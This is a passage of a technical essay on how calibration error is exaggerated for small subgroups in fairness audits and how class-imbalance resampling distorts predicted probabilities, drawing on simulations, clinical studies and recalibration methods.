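Suppose a score gives 0.1 to everyone in a bin of n people, and 0.1 is their true risk. The observed frequency varies from sample to sample around 0.1, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/n). It is too high about as often as too low, so the signed gaps average zero over many samples. But ECE takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, and a gap of −0.02 then counts the same as one of +0.02. For a normally distributed error with mean zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error:

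expected gap = √(2/π) × √(0.1 × 0.9/n).

In a bin of 1,000 people, the standard error is 0.0095 and the expected gap is about 0.008. In a bin of 50 people, the standard error is 0.042 and the expected gap is about 0.034. If the larger bin comes from the majority and the smaller one from a minority, the score's calibration looks over four times worse for the minority, even though it is perfect for both groups.

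Adding bins makes the problem worse. If the same 1,000 people fall into ten bins of 100, each bin has an expected gap of 0.024, so the ECE is also about 0.024. Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors, as the single crowded bin hid the reversed score.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the effect "folding", because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the error distribution onto the positive half. Folding matters only when chance can change the sign of the estimated error. In their example, which compares two points on the calibration curve, a true error of 0.010 produces an average estimate of 0.025, while a true error of 0.045 produces 0.047. The exaggeration is therefore greatest for well-calibrated scores.

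### Fewer events, less precision

When the outcome is rarer, the expected gap is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the risk. For 1,000 people with a correct score of 0.01, the expected gap is 0.0025, or 25% of the risk. For the same number of people with a correct score of 0.1, it is 0.008, or 8% of the risk. The standard error relative to the risk is roughly 1/√(number of expected positives), so relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of positives, not the number of people. A sample of 1,000 people with a 1% risk and a sample of 100 people with a 10% risk each have about ten positives, so they give about the same relative precision.

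In a bin of 50 people who each have a risk of 0.01, the expected number of events is 0.5. In 60% of samples, no one has the outcome. The average gap between the observed rate and the true risk is 0.012, which is larger than the risk itself.

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 people from the majority and 500 from a minority. Both groups have the same mix of risks as the earlier population with a 1% base rate, and the score is correct for everybody. With one bin for each level of risk, the expected ECE is 0.0011 for the majority and 0.0048 for the minority, a gap caused only by the difference in sample size. The minority's figure is more than three quarters of 0.0062, the ECE of the doubled score, which really was miscalibrated.

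### Simulations in which the true error is known

Simulations can measure this bias because the researcher chooses the true risks. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) drew scores evenly from 0 to 1. The true risk equalled the score in one test and the square of the score in the other, where a score of 0.5 meant a risk of 0.25. They drew outcomes at random from the true risks, computed several calibration measures, and repeated each experiment 100 times at different sample sizes.

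The true calibration error is 0 in the first test and 0.167 in the second. In small samples, ordinary ECE with 15 bins was much too high, especially for the perfectly calibrated score, and so was ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. According to the formula for the expected gap, a perfectly calibrated score in this design has an expected ECE of about 0.07 in a group of 300 people and 0.022 in a group of 3,000. The least biased measure was Petersen and colleagues' combination of two earlier corrections, debiasing and an adaptive number of bins. But half the simulated people had the outcome when the score was perfectly calibrated, so the experiment doesn't test how well the corrections work when the outcome is rare.

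Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, asked how large a calibration error must be for an audit to detect it. With a 5% risk of falsely declaring a perfectly calibrated score miscalibrated, detecting an error of two percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable. These simulations also drew scores evenly from 0 to 1. For a rare outcome, smaller errors would be detectable, but an error of two percentage points would then be very large.

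Sadatsafavi and colleagues repeated the exercise on real patients, using a trial of 40,830 people with heart attacks, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a model to 8,830 of them and measured its integrated calibration index (a curve-based measure) in random samples of the rest. The average index was 0.0130 in samples of 500, 0.0048 in samples of 8,000 and 0.0044 in the full 32,000. The model and population were the same, so only sample size caused the differences. In a sample of 500, with about 35 deaths, a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.0120. An auditor comparing a subgroup of 500 with one of 8,000 would have reported 2.7 times as much calibration error in the smaller group.

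A gap between groups may still be real. Small groups often have a small share of the training data as well, and a model may be worse calibrated for them. The uncorrected index rises both when calibration is worse and when the sample is small, so it cannot show which caused the gap.

### The deepfake study: gaps caused by tied scores

False gaps can have causes other than small samples. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) studied the calibration of detectors for deepfakes, images in which software has altered or invented a face. An earlier version of the paper had reported significant calibration gaps by gender, age and skin appearance, but these turned out to come from the way the calibration software filled its bins.

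To form equal-mass bins, the software first sorts the cases by score. A common type of sorting leaves cases with the same score in the order of the data file. Biswas's file listed real and fake images in separate blocks, so tied images went into bins that were almost entirely real or almost entirely fake, and the observed frequency in each bin was close to 0 or 1. Many images were tied because Biswas had recalibrated the scores with *isotonic regression*, which fits a rising step function and gives every image on a step the same score.

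In one case, nearly all the images received a score of 0.838, and 83.0% of them were fake. The true calibration error was 0.008, but the software calculated 0.268. The same fault could affect the base-rate score in the population of 10,000, where that score's correct ECE is 0. If the file lists the 100 positives together at the end, ten equal-mass bins give the base-rate score an ECE of 0.018, almost three times the doubled score's ECE.

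Biswas corrected the fault by adding a tiny random number to each score before sorting, which scatters tied cases across the bins. The calibration error of every subgroup fell by a factor of two to four, and the gender gap changed sign. None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. For age, the worst group's error exceeded the overall error by 0.045 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.062).

That interval is wide because the test images showed only 70 different people. Images of the same person are not independent, so Biswas resampled whole people when computing the intervals. After the correction, there is no longer evidence of a gap, but the detector may still not be equally well calibrated for everyone. The data are compatible with an excess error of six percentage points in one age group.

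### Estimators with less bias

Equal-mass bins are the simplest remedy for sparse bins. Roelofs and colleagues simulated the outputs of ten image classifiers. Most of the scores were close to 1, much as scores for a rare outcome are close to 0. Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins in every comparison, but they do not remove the effect of group size. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, computed ECE with both kinds of bin for 1,248 combinations that included small subgroups, and the two kinds produced closely matching rankings. *KAISEN* concludes that its calibration findings do not depend on the choice of bins, but both kinds of bin exaggerate errors in small groups, so their agreement is not evidence that the gaps are real.

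A *debiased* estimator subtracts the part of the error that chance would be expected to produce. This is easiest with squared gaps, because the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed frequency. For a bin of n people with mean prediction s̄ and observed frequency ȳ, the corrected squared gap is

(ȳ − s̄)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1).

Suppose 8 of 50 people with a score of 0.1 have the outcome. The raw gap is 0.06, and its square is 0.0036. The correction subtracts 0.0027 and leaves 0.0009, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.03. The analyst averages the corrected squares over bins and then takes the square root, or sets the result to zero if the average is negative.

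When the outcome is very rare, the correction is unreliable for an auditor who has only one sample. If nobody in a bin has the outcome, ȳ is 0 and the formula subtracts nothing, although chance may explain the whole gap. This happens in 60% of samples in the bin of 50 people with a risk of 0.01. The formula is right on average because it subtracts too much in some other samples.

The *sweep* estimator of Roelofs and colleagues sets the number of equal-mass bins from the data. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. A fall suggests that the bins have become too small, so the procedure returns to the previous number of bins. On realistic classifiers, its average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator, but the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated scores.

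The sweep assumes that people with higher scores have higher risks. The reversed score from the 1% population breaks this assumption. With two bins, the observed frequency already falls from the lower-scoring bin to the higher-scoring one, so the procedure goes back to a single bin and reports an error of 0. A score that ranks a neglected group in the wrong order could also get an error of 0 this way.

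For smooth calibration curves, Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose *inversion*, which estimates the true error that would, on average, produce the observed error, given the standard error at each point of the curve. Their preferred version shrinks the whole error curve by one common factor, or to zero if the observed index is no higher than a perfectly calibrated model would produce. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, it reduced the average index from 0.0245 to 0.0083. In the heart attack data, it reduced the index from 0.0130 to 0.0067 for 500 patients and from 0.0048 to 0.0033 for 8,000, so the smaller sample still looked about twice as badly calibrated.

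Another approach prevents folding by choosing the sign of each gap in advance. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a recalibration function on separate data and uses it to predict whether each score is too high or too low. The gaps in the evaluation data then count as positive or negative according to that prediction, so chance errors can cancel. To estimate the absolute error, the function only has to predict the direction correctly. Wrong predictions make the estimate too low, which is a real risk in a small group with little data for fitting the function.

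For the miscalibrated models in Sadatsafavi and colleagues' simulations, inversion reduced the average bias from 0.0087 to 0.0024, but the typical distance between the estimate and the truth hardly changed, from 0.0127 to 0.0124. A corrected figure for a small group is less likely to be too high, but it may still be far off.

### Bootstrap intervals and simulated outcomes

An audit should therefore report an interval for each group. The auditor can compute it with the *bootstrap*, by drawing people at random from the group, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recomputing the measure. After a few hundred repeats, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Petersen and colleagues used this method on a model that predicted reoffending among young people in Catalonia. Their test data had about 930 people, with 41 overlapping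 groups of at least 100. The intervals for the small groups were so wide that Petersen and colleagues considered reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible.

The second example, a model of depression, had about 160,000 people in the test data and a minimum group size of 2,000. Some groups were clearly better calibrated than others, and the worse ones tended to be small. Part of that pattern may be due to chance, because a bootstrap sample repeats the random errors of the original data and adds new ones, while the debiased measure subtracts only one round of error. The bootstrap results therefore remain too high, especially in small groups.

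Intervals for ECE and similar measures also exclude zero even when the score is perfectly calibrated, because an average of absolute gaps is practically never zero. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying inversion inside every bootstrap sample, which allows some results to be exactly zero, but nobody has yet tested how often such intervals contain the true value. Signed measures such as the calibration intercept and the observed-to-expected ratio avoid the problem. Chance can move them above or below their ideal value, so their intervals can include it.

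Auditors can also simulate the calibration error that a perfectly calibrated score would show in a group. They keep everyone's score, draw an artificial outcome for each person with a probability equal to that score, and compute the calibration error. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distribution of the error under perfect calibration for that group's size, mix of scores and bins. If only 5% of the simulated errors exceed the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the minority of 500 people, the simulated errors would average 0.0048, so an observed ECE of 0.005 would be no reason for concern.

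### Counting the predictions that fail a test

The *test-based calibration error* (TCE) is the percentage of scores that a significance test rejects. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) sort people into bins, then test each person's score by checking whether the number of positives in the bin would be surprising if everyone there had that risk. Because the test accounts for the smaller variation of rare outcomes, TCE does not shrink with the base rate as ECE does.

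In their simulation, a well-calibrated model of a balanced outcome had an ECE of 0.0138. A second model, trained on data with a base rate of 1% and tested on people none of whom had the outcome, had a lower ECE of 0.0094. The second model therefore looked better calibrated by ECE, although all its predictions were too high. The TCE was 7% for the first model and 96% for the second.

However, TCE is also biased when used to compare groups, because a test is more likely to reject a miscalibrated score when it has more data. Suppose the score is 0.2 for people whose risk is 0.1. A test at the 5% level would reject that score almost every time in a bin of 1,000 people, but in only 43% of samples in a bin of 50. TCE may therefore make small groups look better calibrated than they are, whereas ECE makes them look worse. In a very large group, the test can also reject scores whose errors are too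 small to affect any decision.

### Searching many subgroups

The number of subgroups grows quickly as characteristics combine. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from three characteristics with two categories each, one with three categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. With just 40 separate groups, an auditor who tests each at the 5% level will get two false alarms on average, and has an 87% chance of at least one, even if the score is perfectly calibrated in every group.

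In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) construct bounds that hold for all the groups at once. They draw bootstrap samples from the whole data set and measure how far each group's figure moves from its original value. After scaling these movements for group size, they record the largest in each sample and use a high percentile of these maximums to set the margin of error for every group. The method works for averages, so it can bound the mean difference between outcome and score in each group, but not the group's ECE. In one simulation, bounds designed to hold in 90% of samples held in 84% with 100 observations and in about 90% with 1,600.

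Cherian and Candès also offer a less strict procedure for auditors who want a list of groups to investigate. It limits the expected share of false alarms on the list, for example to 10%.

Both procedures need a predefined list or family of groups. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a badly calibrated subgroup exists anywhere in the data. The auditor chooses a tolerance, such as 2.5 percentage points, splits the data in two, and trains several models on the first part to predict where the score is likely to be wrong. For each model, the auditor ranks the people in the second part by predicted error. Starting with the largest predicted error, the auditor adds up their actual errors beyond the tolerance, weighted by the predictions. If there is a badly calibrated subgroup, the total climbs steeply at first and then levels off or falls.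 The test statistic is the highest total reached with any model, and the auditor simulates outcomes to see how high it would go by chance.

Feng and colleagues applied the test to a model of one-year mortality at a San Francisco hospital. With audit samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients, its detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other tests. Further analysis suggested that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. The test only detects whether such a group exists, so the group's boundaries need checking on new data. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) includes that step, using separate hospitals to develop the model, discover suspicious groups, and audit them. It checks only the mean error in each group, which requires far fewer events than estimating a full calibration curve.

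### How many events an audit needs

A common rule of thumb in medical statistics, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues repeat in *Calibration*, is that a calibration curve requires at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it. When the outcome is rare, it is hard to find 200 people who had it. A fairness audit needs that many in every group, since 200 in the whole sample may include only a handful from a minority.

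A group that makes up 5% of the sample and has a base rate of 2% supplies one event for every 1,000 people in the sample. The table below shows how precisely an auditor could estimate such a group's observed-to-expected ratio if the score were right on average and the observed ratio were exactly 1.

| Whole sample | People in the group | Events in the group | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
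| 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.54 to 1.85 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.82 to 1.21 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.87 to 1.15 |

Ten events in a group of 10,000 are too few to rule out that the true number of positives is 80% higher than the score implies. If the other 95% of the sample has the same base rate, it has 190 events and an interval of 0.87 to 1.15. Even 200 events don't allow much detail. Divided equally among ten bins, they leave 20 in each, so the observed frequency in a bin has a standard error of about 22% of the risk.

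Auditors can reach 200 events with fewer than 200,000 people if they sample the groups separately. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most efficient sample for comparing error rates is divided according to how variable the measure is in each group, rather than each group's share of the population. By the same reasoning, 10,000 people from the small group and 10,000 from the rest would be enough for the overall ratio if the base rates are similar. Auditors can oversample the small group but not people with the outcome, because oversampling those people would change the base rate against which the score is checked.

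When the extra data do not exist, the verdict depends on the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an "optimist's" test, in which a model counts as fair until the data show otherwise, with a "pessimist's" test, in which it counts as unfair until the data show otherwise. Suppose an auditor applies both tests to calibration and tolerates ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. With ten events and an observed ratio of 1, the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, so the score passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. With 200 events and the same ratio, the score passes both tests because the whole interval lies within the tolerated range.

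## Training experiments: what correcting class imbalance does to probabilities

Auditors must not oversample people with the outcome, but many developers deliberately do so in a score's training data. They hope a model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives will find more of the rare cases. The score usually ranks people about as well as it would have without oversampling, but it greatly overstates their risk.

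### Ways to balance the classes

Suppose a developer has training data like the earlier population of 10,000 people, with 100 positives and 9,900 negatives.

*Random undersampling* discards negatives at random until only 100 are left. The model then trains on 200 people, and the data from the other 9,800 is wasted.

*Random oversampling* keeps everybody and draws positives again, with replacement, until there are 9,900 of them. Each positive person appears about 99 times.

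*SMOTE* (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates synthetic positive cases. For each real positive, it finds the most similar other positives, usually five, and places new cases at random points on the lines connecting it to them. For example, it might use two patients aged 60 and 70, with tumours of 40 and 80 millimetres, to create a synthetic patient aged 65 with a tumour of 60 millimetres.

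*Class weights* change the penalty for errors and leave the data unchanged. Here, an error on a positive case would count 99 times as much as an error on a negative one.

### The shift in the log-odds

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a person with characteristics x is positive are

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [f(x | Y = 1) / f(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the base rate and f(x | Y = 1) describes how common these characteristics are among positives. Undersampling keeps a share b of the negatives, chosen without regard to x. Both f terms stay the same, but the ratio of positives to negatives grows by a factor of 1/b. If p is a person's true risk, a model that fits the undersampled data perfectly therefore gives a probability q with

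q / (1 − q) = (1/b) × p / (1 − p).

At a base rate of 1%, b is 100/9,900, or 1/99. Everyone's predicted odds come out 99 times too high, which adds ln 99, or about 4.6, to the log-odds. Balancing only partway adds less. For example, raising the share of positives from 1% to 20% adds ln(99/4), or about 3.2.

Solving for p gives the *prior-shift correction*:

p = bq / (bq − q + 1).

For q = 0.5 and b = 1/99, the numerator is 0.5/99 and the denominator is 0.5/99 + 0.5, so p = 0.01. A person with a predicted probability of 0.5 from the balanced model therefore has the average risk of the population.

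In the example, the balanced model predicts 0.28 for people with a risk of 0.004 and 0.93 for those with a risk of 0.124. Its predictions add up to about 3,170 positives among the 10,000 people, but only 100 are positive. At a decision threshold of 0.1 it selects everybody, for a net benefit of −0.10, compared with 0.0013 for the correct score. The AUC is the same for both, because the shift doesn't change anybody's rank. *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) analyses this combination of unchanged ranking and distorted probabilities and shows how to adjust the threshold to match. Here the threshold of 0.1 becomes 0.917, which selects only the 500 high-risk people, as the correct score does at 0.1.

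Oversampling and class weights should have the same effect as undersampling, since multiplying the positives by 99 changes the class ratio as much as dividing the negatives by 99. SMOTE's effect is less predictable because its synthetic cases also change f(x | Y = 1), the distribution of features among the positives.

### Logistic regression

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues started the current debate with a study that tested logistic regression in 24 simulated scenarios. The scenarios had 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and base rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each scenario, the researchers generated 2,000 training sets, balanced them by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, and tested the models on 100,000 new cases with the original base rate.

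The main measure was the calibration intercept, which is negative when predictions are too high. The formula gives an intercept of −0.85 at a base rate of 30%, −2.20 at 10% and −4.60 at 1%. After balancing, the median intercepts were −0.7 or lower at 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. Without balancing, the medians were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUC.

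The ovarian tumour data gave the same result. The training set had 518 malignant tumours among 2,695 women, so the formula gives an intercept of −ln(2,177/518), or −1.44. The actual intercepts after balancing ranged from −1.32 for SMOTE to −1.50 for undersampling, compared with about 0.05 for the models trained without balancing. Every model had an AUC of 0.79 or 0.80. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, meaning that referring nobody would have been better than following them.

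The formula doesn't account for the calibration slope, which was often below 1 after balancing, a sign that predictions were too extreme. This happened most consistently with SMOTE. With undersampling, the cause was probably the small number of people left in the training set. At a base rate of 1%, a training set of 2,500 people has about 25 positives, so undersampling leaves 50 people for estimating up to 24 coefficients. Ordinary logistic regression failed completely in that scenario.

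### More flexible algorithms

Developers increasingly use models that are more flexible than logistic regression. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024; published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2025) extended the simulations to random forests (which average many decision trees), XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it) and support vector machines. It also included two algorithms with undersampling built in. The 18 scenarios had base rates of 50%, 20% or 2%, again with 2,000 data sets each.

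At an outcome rate of 20%, the four ordinary algorithms were well calibrated without any balancing. Balancing made the predictions too high in every case except the random forest trained on oversampled data, which stayed well calibrated. The two algorithms with built-in undersampling had intercepts of −1.27 and −1.30, close to the −1.39 that the formula gives.

At 2%, the slopes varied widely. The training sets had 1,797 cases, about 36 of them positive. The table gives the median slope, with the median AUC in brackets.

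| Algorithm | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 (0.84) | 0.54 (0.82) | 0.72 (0.84) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Support vector machine | 1.41 (0.71) | 0.96 (0.84) | 0.14 (0.80) | 0.16 (0.80) |
| Random forest | 0.63 (0.78) | 1.18 (0.82) | 0.53 (0.81) | 0.48 (0.80) |
| XGBoost | 0.84 (0.82) | 0.52 (0.79) | 0.25 (0.76) | 0.22 (0.78) |

A slope of 0.14 means the predictions are far too extreme. If the support vector machine gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differ by a factor of only about 1.4 (10^0.14). This is probably because a flexible algorithm can fit a small region tightly around every repeated or synthetic case, and then makes near-certain predictions that turn out to be overconfident for new patients.

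The table also contains the best evidence in favour of balancing. Undersampling raised the AUC of the support vector machine from 0.71 to 0.84 and brought its calibration slope close to 1. The random forest improved too. But plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.84 on the original data, so a developer could have ranked cases equally well by choosing a simpler model.

Models trained without correcting the imbalance were not always well calibrated either. Their calibration intercepts were centred on zero, but with so few positives, their calibration curves varied a great deal between simulated data sets.

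Carriero and colleagues then trained the same models on the intensive care records of 976 patients and tested them on those of 33,122. About 17% of the patients died within 90 days. Every balanced model overestimated the risk of death, including the random forest trained on oversampled data. The forest's good calibration in the simulations may therefore depend on the kind of data.

### Ten clinical data sets

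In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) studied how correcting class imbalance affects the probabilities predicted by published clinical models. They asked the original developers of several models to retrain them with only the class mix changed, and tested the retrained models on data with the original mix. The ten data sets cover 605,842 patients and have base rates from 1.9% to 34.9%.

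The median AUC was slightly lower after balancing, by 0.002 for oversampling, 0.004 for undersampling (a difference that could be due to chance) and 0.01 for SMOTE. The median Brier score rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. For undiagnosed diabetes, with a base rate of 4%, undersampling raised XGBoost's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting the base rate for everybody would have scored 0.038.

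Andersen and colleagues report intercepts for each model but do not compare them with the formula. The table shows this comparison for five of the models.

| Outcome and algorithm | Base rate | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Elevated ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
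| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |

For logistic regression, the formula is accurate to within a tenth whichever method the developer uses. It also works for boosted trees with undersampling, but oversampling and SMOTE can shift those models' predictions much less than the formula gives. This may be because the trees confine the extra positives to small regions and leave predictions elsewhere nearly unchanged.

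Balancing also overstated the risk of death in the sepsis data. The intercepts after balancing are positive, about 2.54, because the outcome there is survival, which 92.6% of patients had. Balancing made the predicted probabilities of survival too low, shifting their log-odds by almost exactly ln(92.6/7.4) = 2.53.

The model of cardiovascular death was badly calibrated even before resampling. Its intercept was −3.30 and its Brier score 0.201, and oversampling barely changed either. At the base rate of about 3% (the study gives both 3.2% and 2.7%), the formula gives a shift of −3.4 to −3.6 for balanced classes, so the original model was already off by nearly that much. Perhaps its developers had already weighted the classes. Either way, this comparison can't show what resampling does to a well-calibrated model.

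For low blood glucose in intensive care, the untreated random forest had a slope of 0.11 and an intercept of −2.73. If the slope had been fixed at 1, that intercept would mean that the predictions were far too high overall. But the Brier score was 0.016, slightly better than the 0.018 of a constant prediction, so the regression probably estimated the slope and intercept together. If so, the intercepts in the study measure overall error only where the slope is close to 1. The 48-hour model had small intercepts with oversampling and SMOTE, but its slopes were 0.66 and 0.71, so those intercepts may not measure overall error either. Its Brier score was 0.037 with oversampling and 0.034 without balancing, which confirms that oversampling shifted the predictions only slightly. The Brier score printed for SMOTE, 0.35, is probably a misprint for 0.035.

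Finally, the stated base rate for the weekly forecasts of low blood glucose in type 1 diabetes is 9.6%, which would give a constant prediction a score of 0.087. The untreated XGBoost model scored 0.138, yet its intercept and slope were nearly perfect. Well-calibrated predictions can't score worse than a constant prediction, so the test data probably had a much higher base rate than stated. These oddities don't change the general result, because the clean comparisons support it on their own.

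### Lost data or a shifted base rate?

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared the methods on five public data sets, using random forests and gradient boosting. The average ECE was 0.052 without balancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. Liu concludes that SMOTE does little harm and that undersampling is the main danger.

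Four of the five data sets have base rates between 24% and 35%, so balancing shifts the log-odds by only 0.6 to 1.2. The fifth, on yeast genes, has 34 positives among 2,417 cases, a base rate of 1.4%, and undersampling raised its ECE from 0.008 to 0.395.

Liu attributes this mainly to lost data, since undersampling leaves only about 50 training cases. As a check, Liu trained the model on a balanced random sample of the same size and got an ECE of 0.397. But that sample is also an undersampled data set, with the same shift and the same loss of data, so the check can't separate the two causes. The shift could explain the whole error. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would give everyone about 0.5, and its ECE here would be 0.5 − 0.014 = 0.486. A better test would be to apply the prior-shift correction to the undersampled model and measure the remaining error.

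Undersampling also makes estimates less precise because it discards data. Suppose we compare the average age of positives and negatives in the population of 10,000. The variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1/100 + 1/9,900, or 0.0101, with all the data, and to 1/100 + 1/100, or 0.02, after undersampling. Discarding 9,800 negatives therefore reduces precision about as much as discarding 50 of the 100 positives would. This is consistent with the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, in which undersampling reduced the AUC most when there were few positives and many predictors.

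Liu also infers from the good result for class weights that the harm comes from altering the data, not from rebalancing the penalties. This can't be right for a model such as logistic regression, because giving a person a weight of 99 produces the same fitted model as including that person 99 times. Tree ensembles may be an exception. Liu let the trees in the random forest grow until each final branch contained only one class, and such a branch predicts 0 or 1 whatever the weights. Developers who use class weights with other models can expect the full shift.

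### What recalibration can repair

Liu found that a single recalibration step removed the damage, while Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration often failed to restore good calibration. The two studies used different kinds of recalibration and looked at different faults.

Carriero and colleagues added one constant to everyone's log-odds. This necessarily set every intercept to zero but left the slopes unchanged, so the support vector machine with a slope of 0.14 stayed at about 0.14. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the same kind of adjustment, fitted to the original training data, and it brought the median intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03 in all but one extreme scenario. Adding a constant corrects the shift in base rate but not predictions that are too extreme.

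On the log-odds scale, Platt's logistic curve, or *Platt scaling*, is

logit p = a + c × logit q,

so it has a factor c to correct the slope as well as a constant a. For the support vector machine, c would be about 0.14. If the analyst fits the curve to q itself and not to its log-odds, as some software does, it can't reproduce the shift exactly. *Isotonic regression*, the step function behind the tied scores in the deepfake study, can correct any error that leaves the order of the scores intact.

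Liu applied both methods to models trained with SMOTE, holding back 30% of the training data for recalibration. Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021 and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025, both below the untreated models' 0.052. This comparison favors resampling, however, because Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models. Gradient boosting had an ECE of 0.082 before any resampling, so most of the error that recalibration removed did not come from SMOTE. The paper also concludes that a single recalibration step corrects undersampled models, which had by far the largest errors, but Liu did not recalibrate those models.

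That conclusion is probably right for the intercept and slope, but recalibration cannot recover lost information. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both keep people in the same order (apart from ties), so even if they calibrate a score perfectly, they cannot restore ranking accuracy that the model lost by training on too few cases. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with a base rate of 2%, oversampling lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.82 to 0.76.

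Recalibration also needs separate data. At a base rate of 1%, holding back 3,000 of 10,000 people provides only about 30 positives for recalibration, so even the overall level of risk is uncertain by 30% to 40% in either direction. Isotonic regression needs even more data. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, note that it tends to overfit small data sets and that the logistic curve suits scores that are normally distributed within each class.

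The prior-shift correction needs no extra data, since the developer knows b. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction of this kind on logistic regression and tree-based models, using simulations and data from a large stroke trial. Calibration was very poor before the correction and generally better after it, while the AUC stayed the same.

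Liu reports that the formula fails for SMOTE. In gradient boosting, the formula changed the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu's explanation is that interpolation changes what positives look like as well as how many there are. That may be part of the reason, but the ECE was already 0.082 without SMOTE because boosting is overconfident, and a formula that adjusts for the base rate can't correct overconfidence. The formula may also have overcorrected, because SMOTE often shifts the predictions of boosted trees by less than the formula assumes. For logistic regression, where SMOTE's intercepts were close to the theoretical ones, the formula should remove most of the error.

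### Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5

People who defend resampling usually point out that an uncorrected model finds hardly any positives. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with a base rate of 1%, the uncorrected models had a median sensitivity of 0% and a median specificity of 100%. Balancing the classes raises sensitivity considerably.

These figures assume that the user acts on every probability above 0.5. A score of 0.5 from a balanced model corresponds, under the correction formula, to the base rate in an untreated model. Balancing the data and keeping the threshold at 0.5 therefore has much the same effect as leaving the data alone and lowering the threshold to the base rate. In the population of 10,000, either policy selects the 500 high-risk people, who include 62 of the 100 positives. In the ovarian data, the balanced models with a threshold of 0.5 and the untreated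 models with a threshold of 0.192 all had sensitivities between 69% and 75% and specificities between 74% and 78%.

Moving the threshold keeps the probabilities meaningful and requires the user to choose the threshold openly. A hospital that balances the training data for a 1% outcome and acts at a threshold of 0.5 has in effect decided to accept 99 false positives for each true positive, perhaps without anyone noticing.

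A better argument for resampling is that it sometimes improves the ranking, which changing the threshold cannot do. It did so for the support vector machine in Carriero and colleagues' simulations. It also did so for the random forest that predicted low blood glucose in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. That data set has 3.7 million measurements, about 68,000 of them low, so discarding most of the normal ones made the estimates only slightly less precise. But the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

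In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867. The gain disappeared after Platt scaling, which required setting aside some of the data and left the average at 0.848. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that resampling followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves discrimination. A developer can check this by comparing the resampled model with one trained without resampling and recalibrated in the same way.

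### Many features and few cases

A recent theory seems to suggest that rare outcomes inflate predicted probabilities even without resampling. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) studies linear classifiers when the number of features is comparable to the number of cases, as with genetic data or the internal features of a neural network. Its model population consists of two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class.

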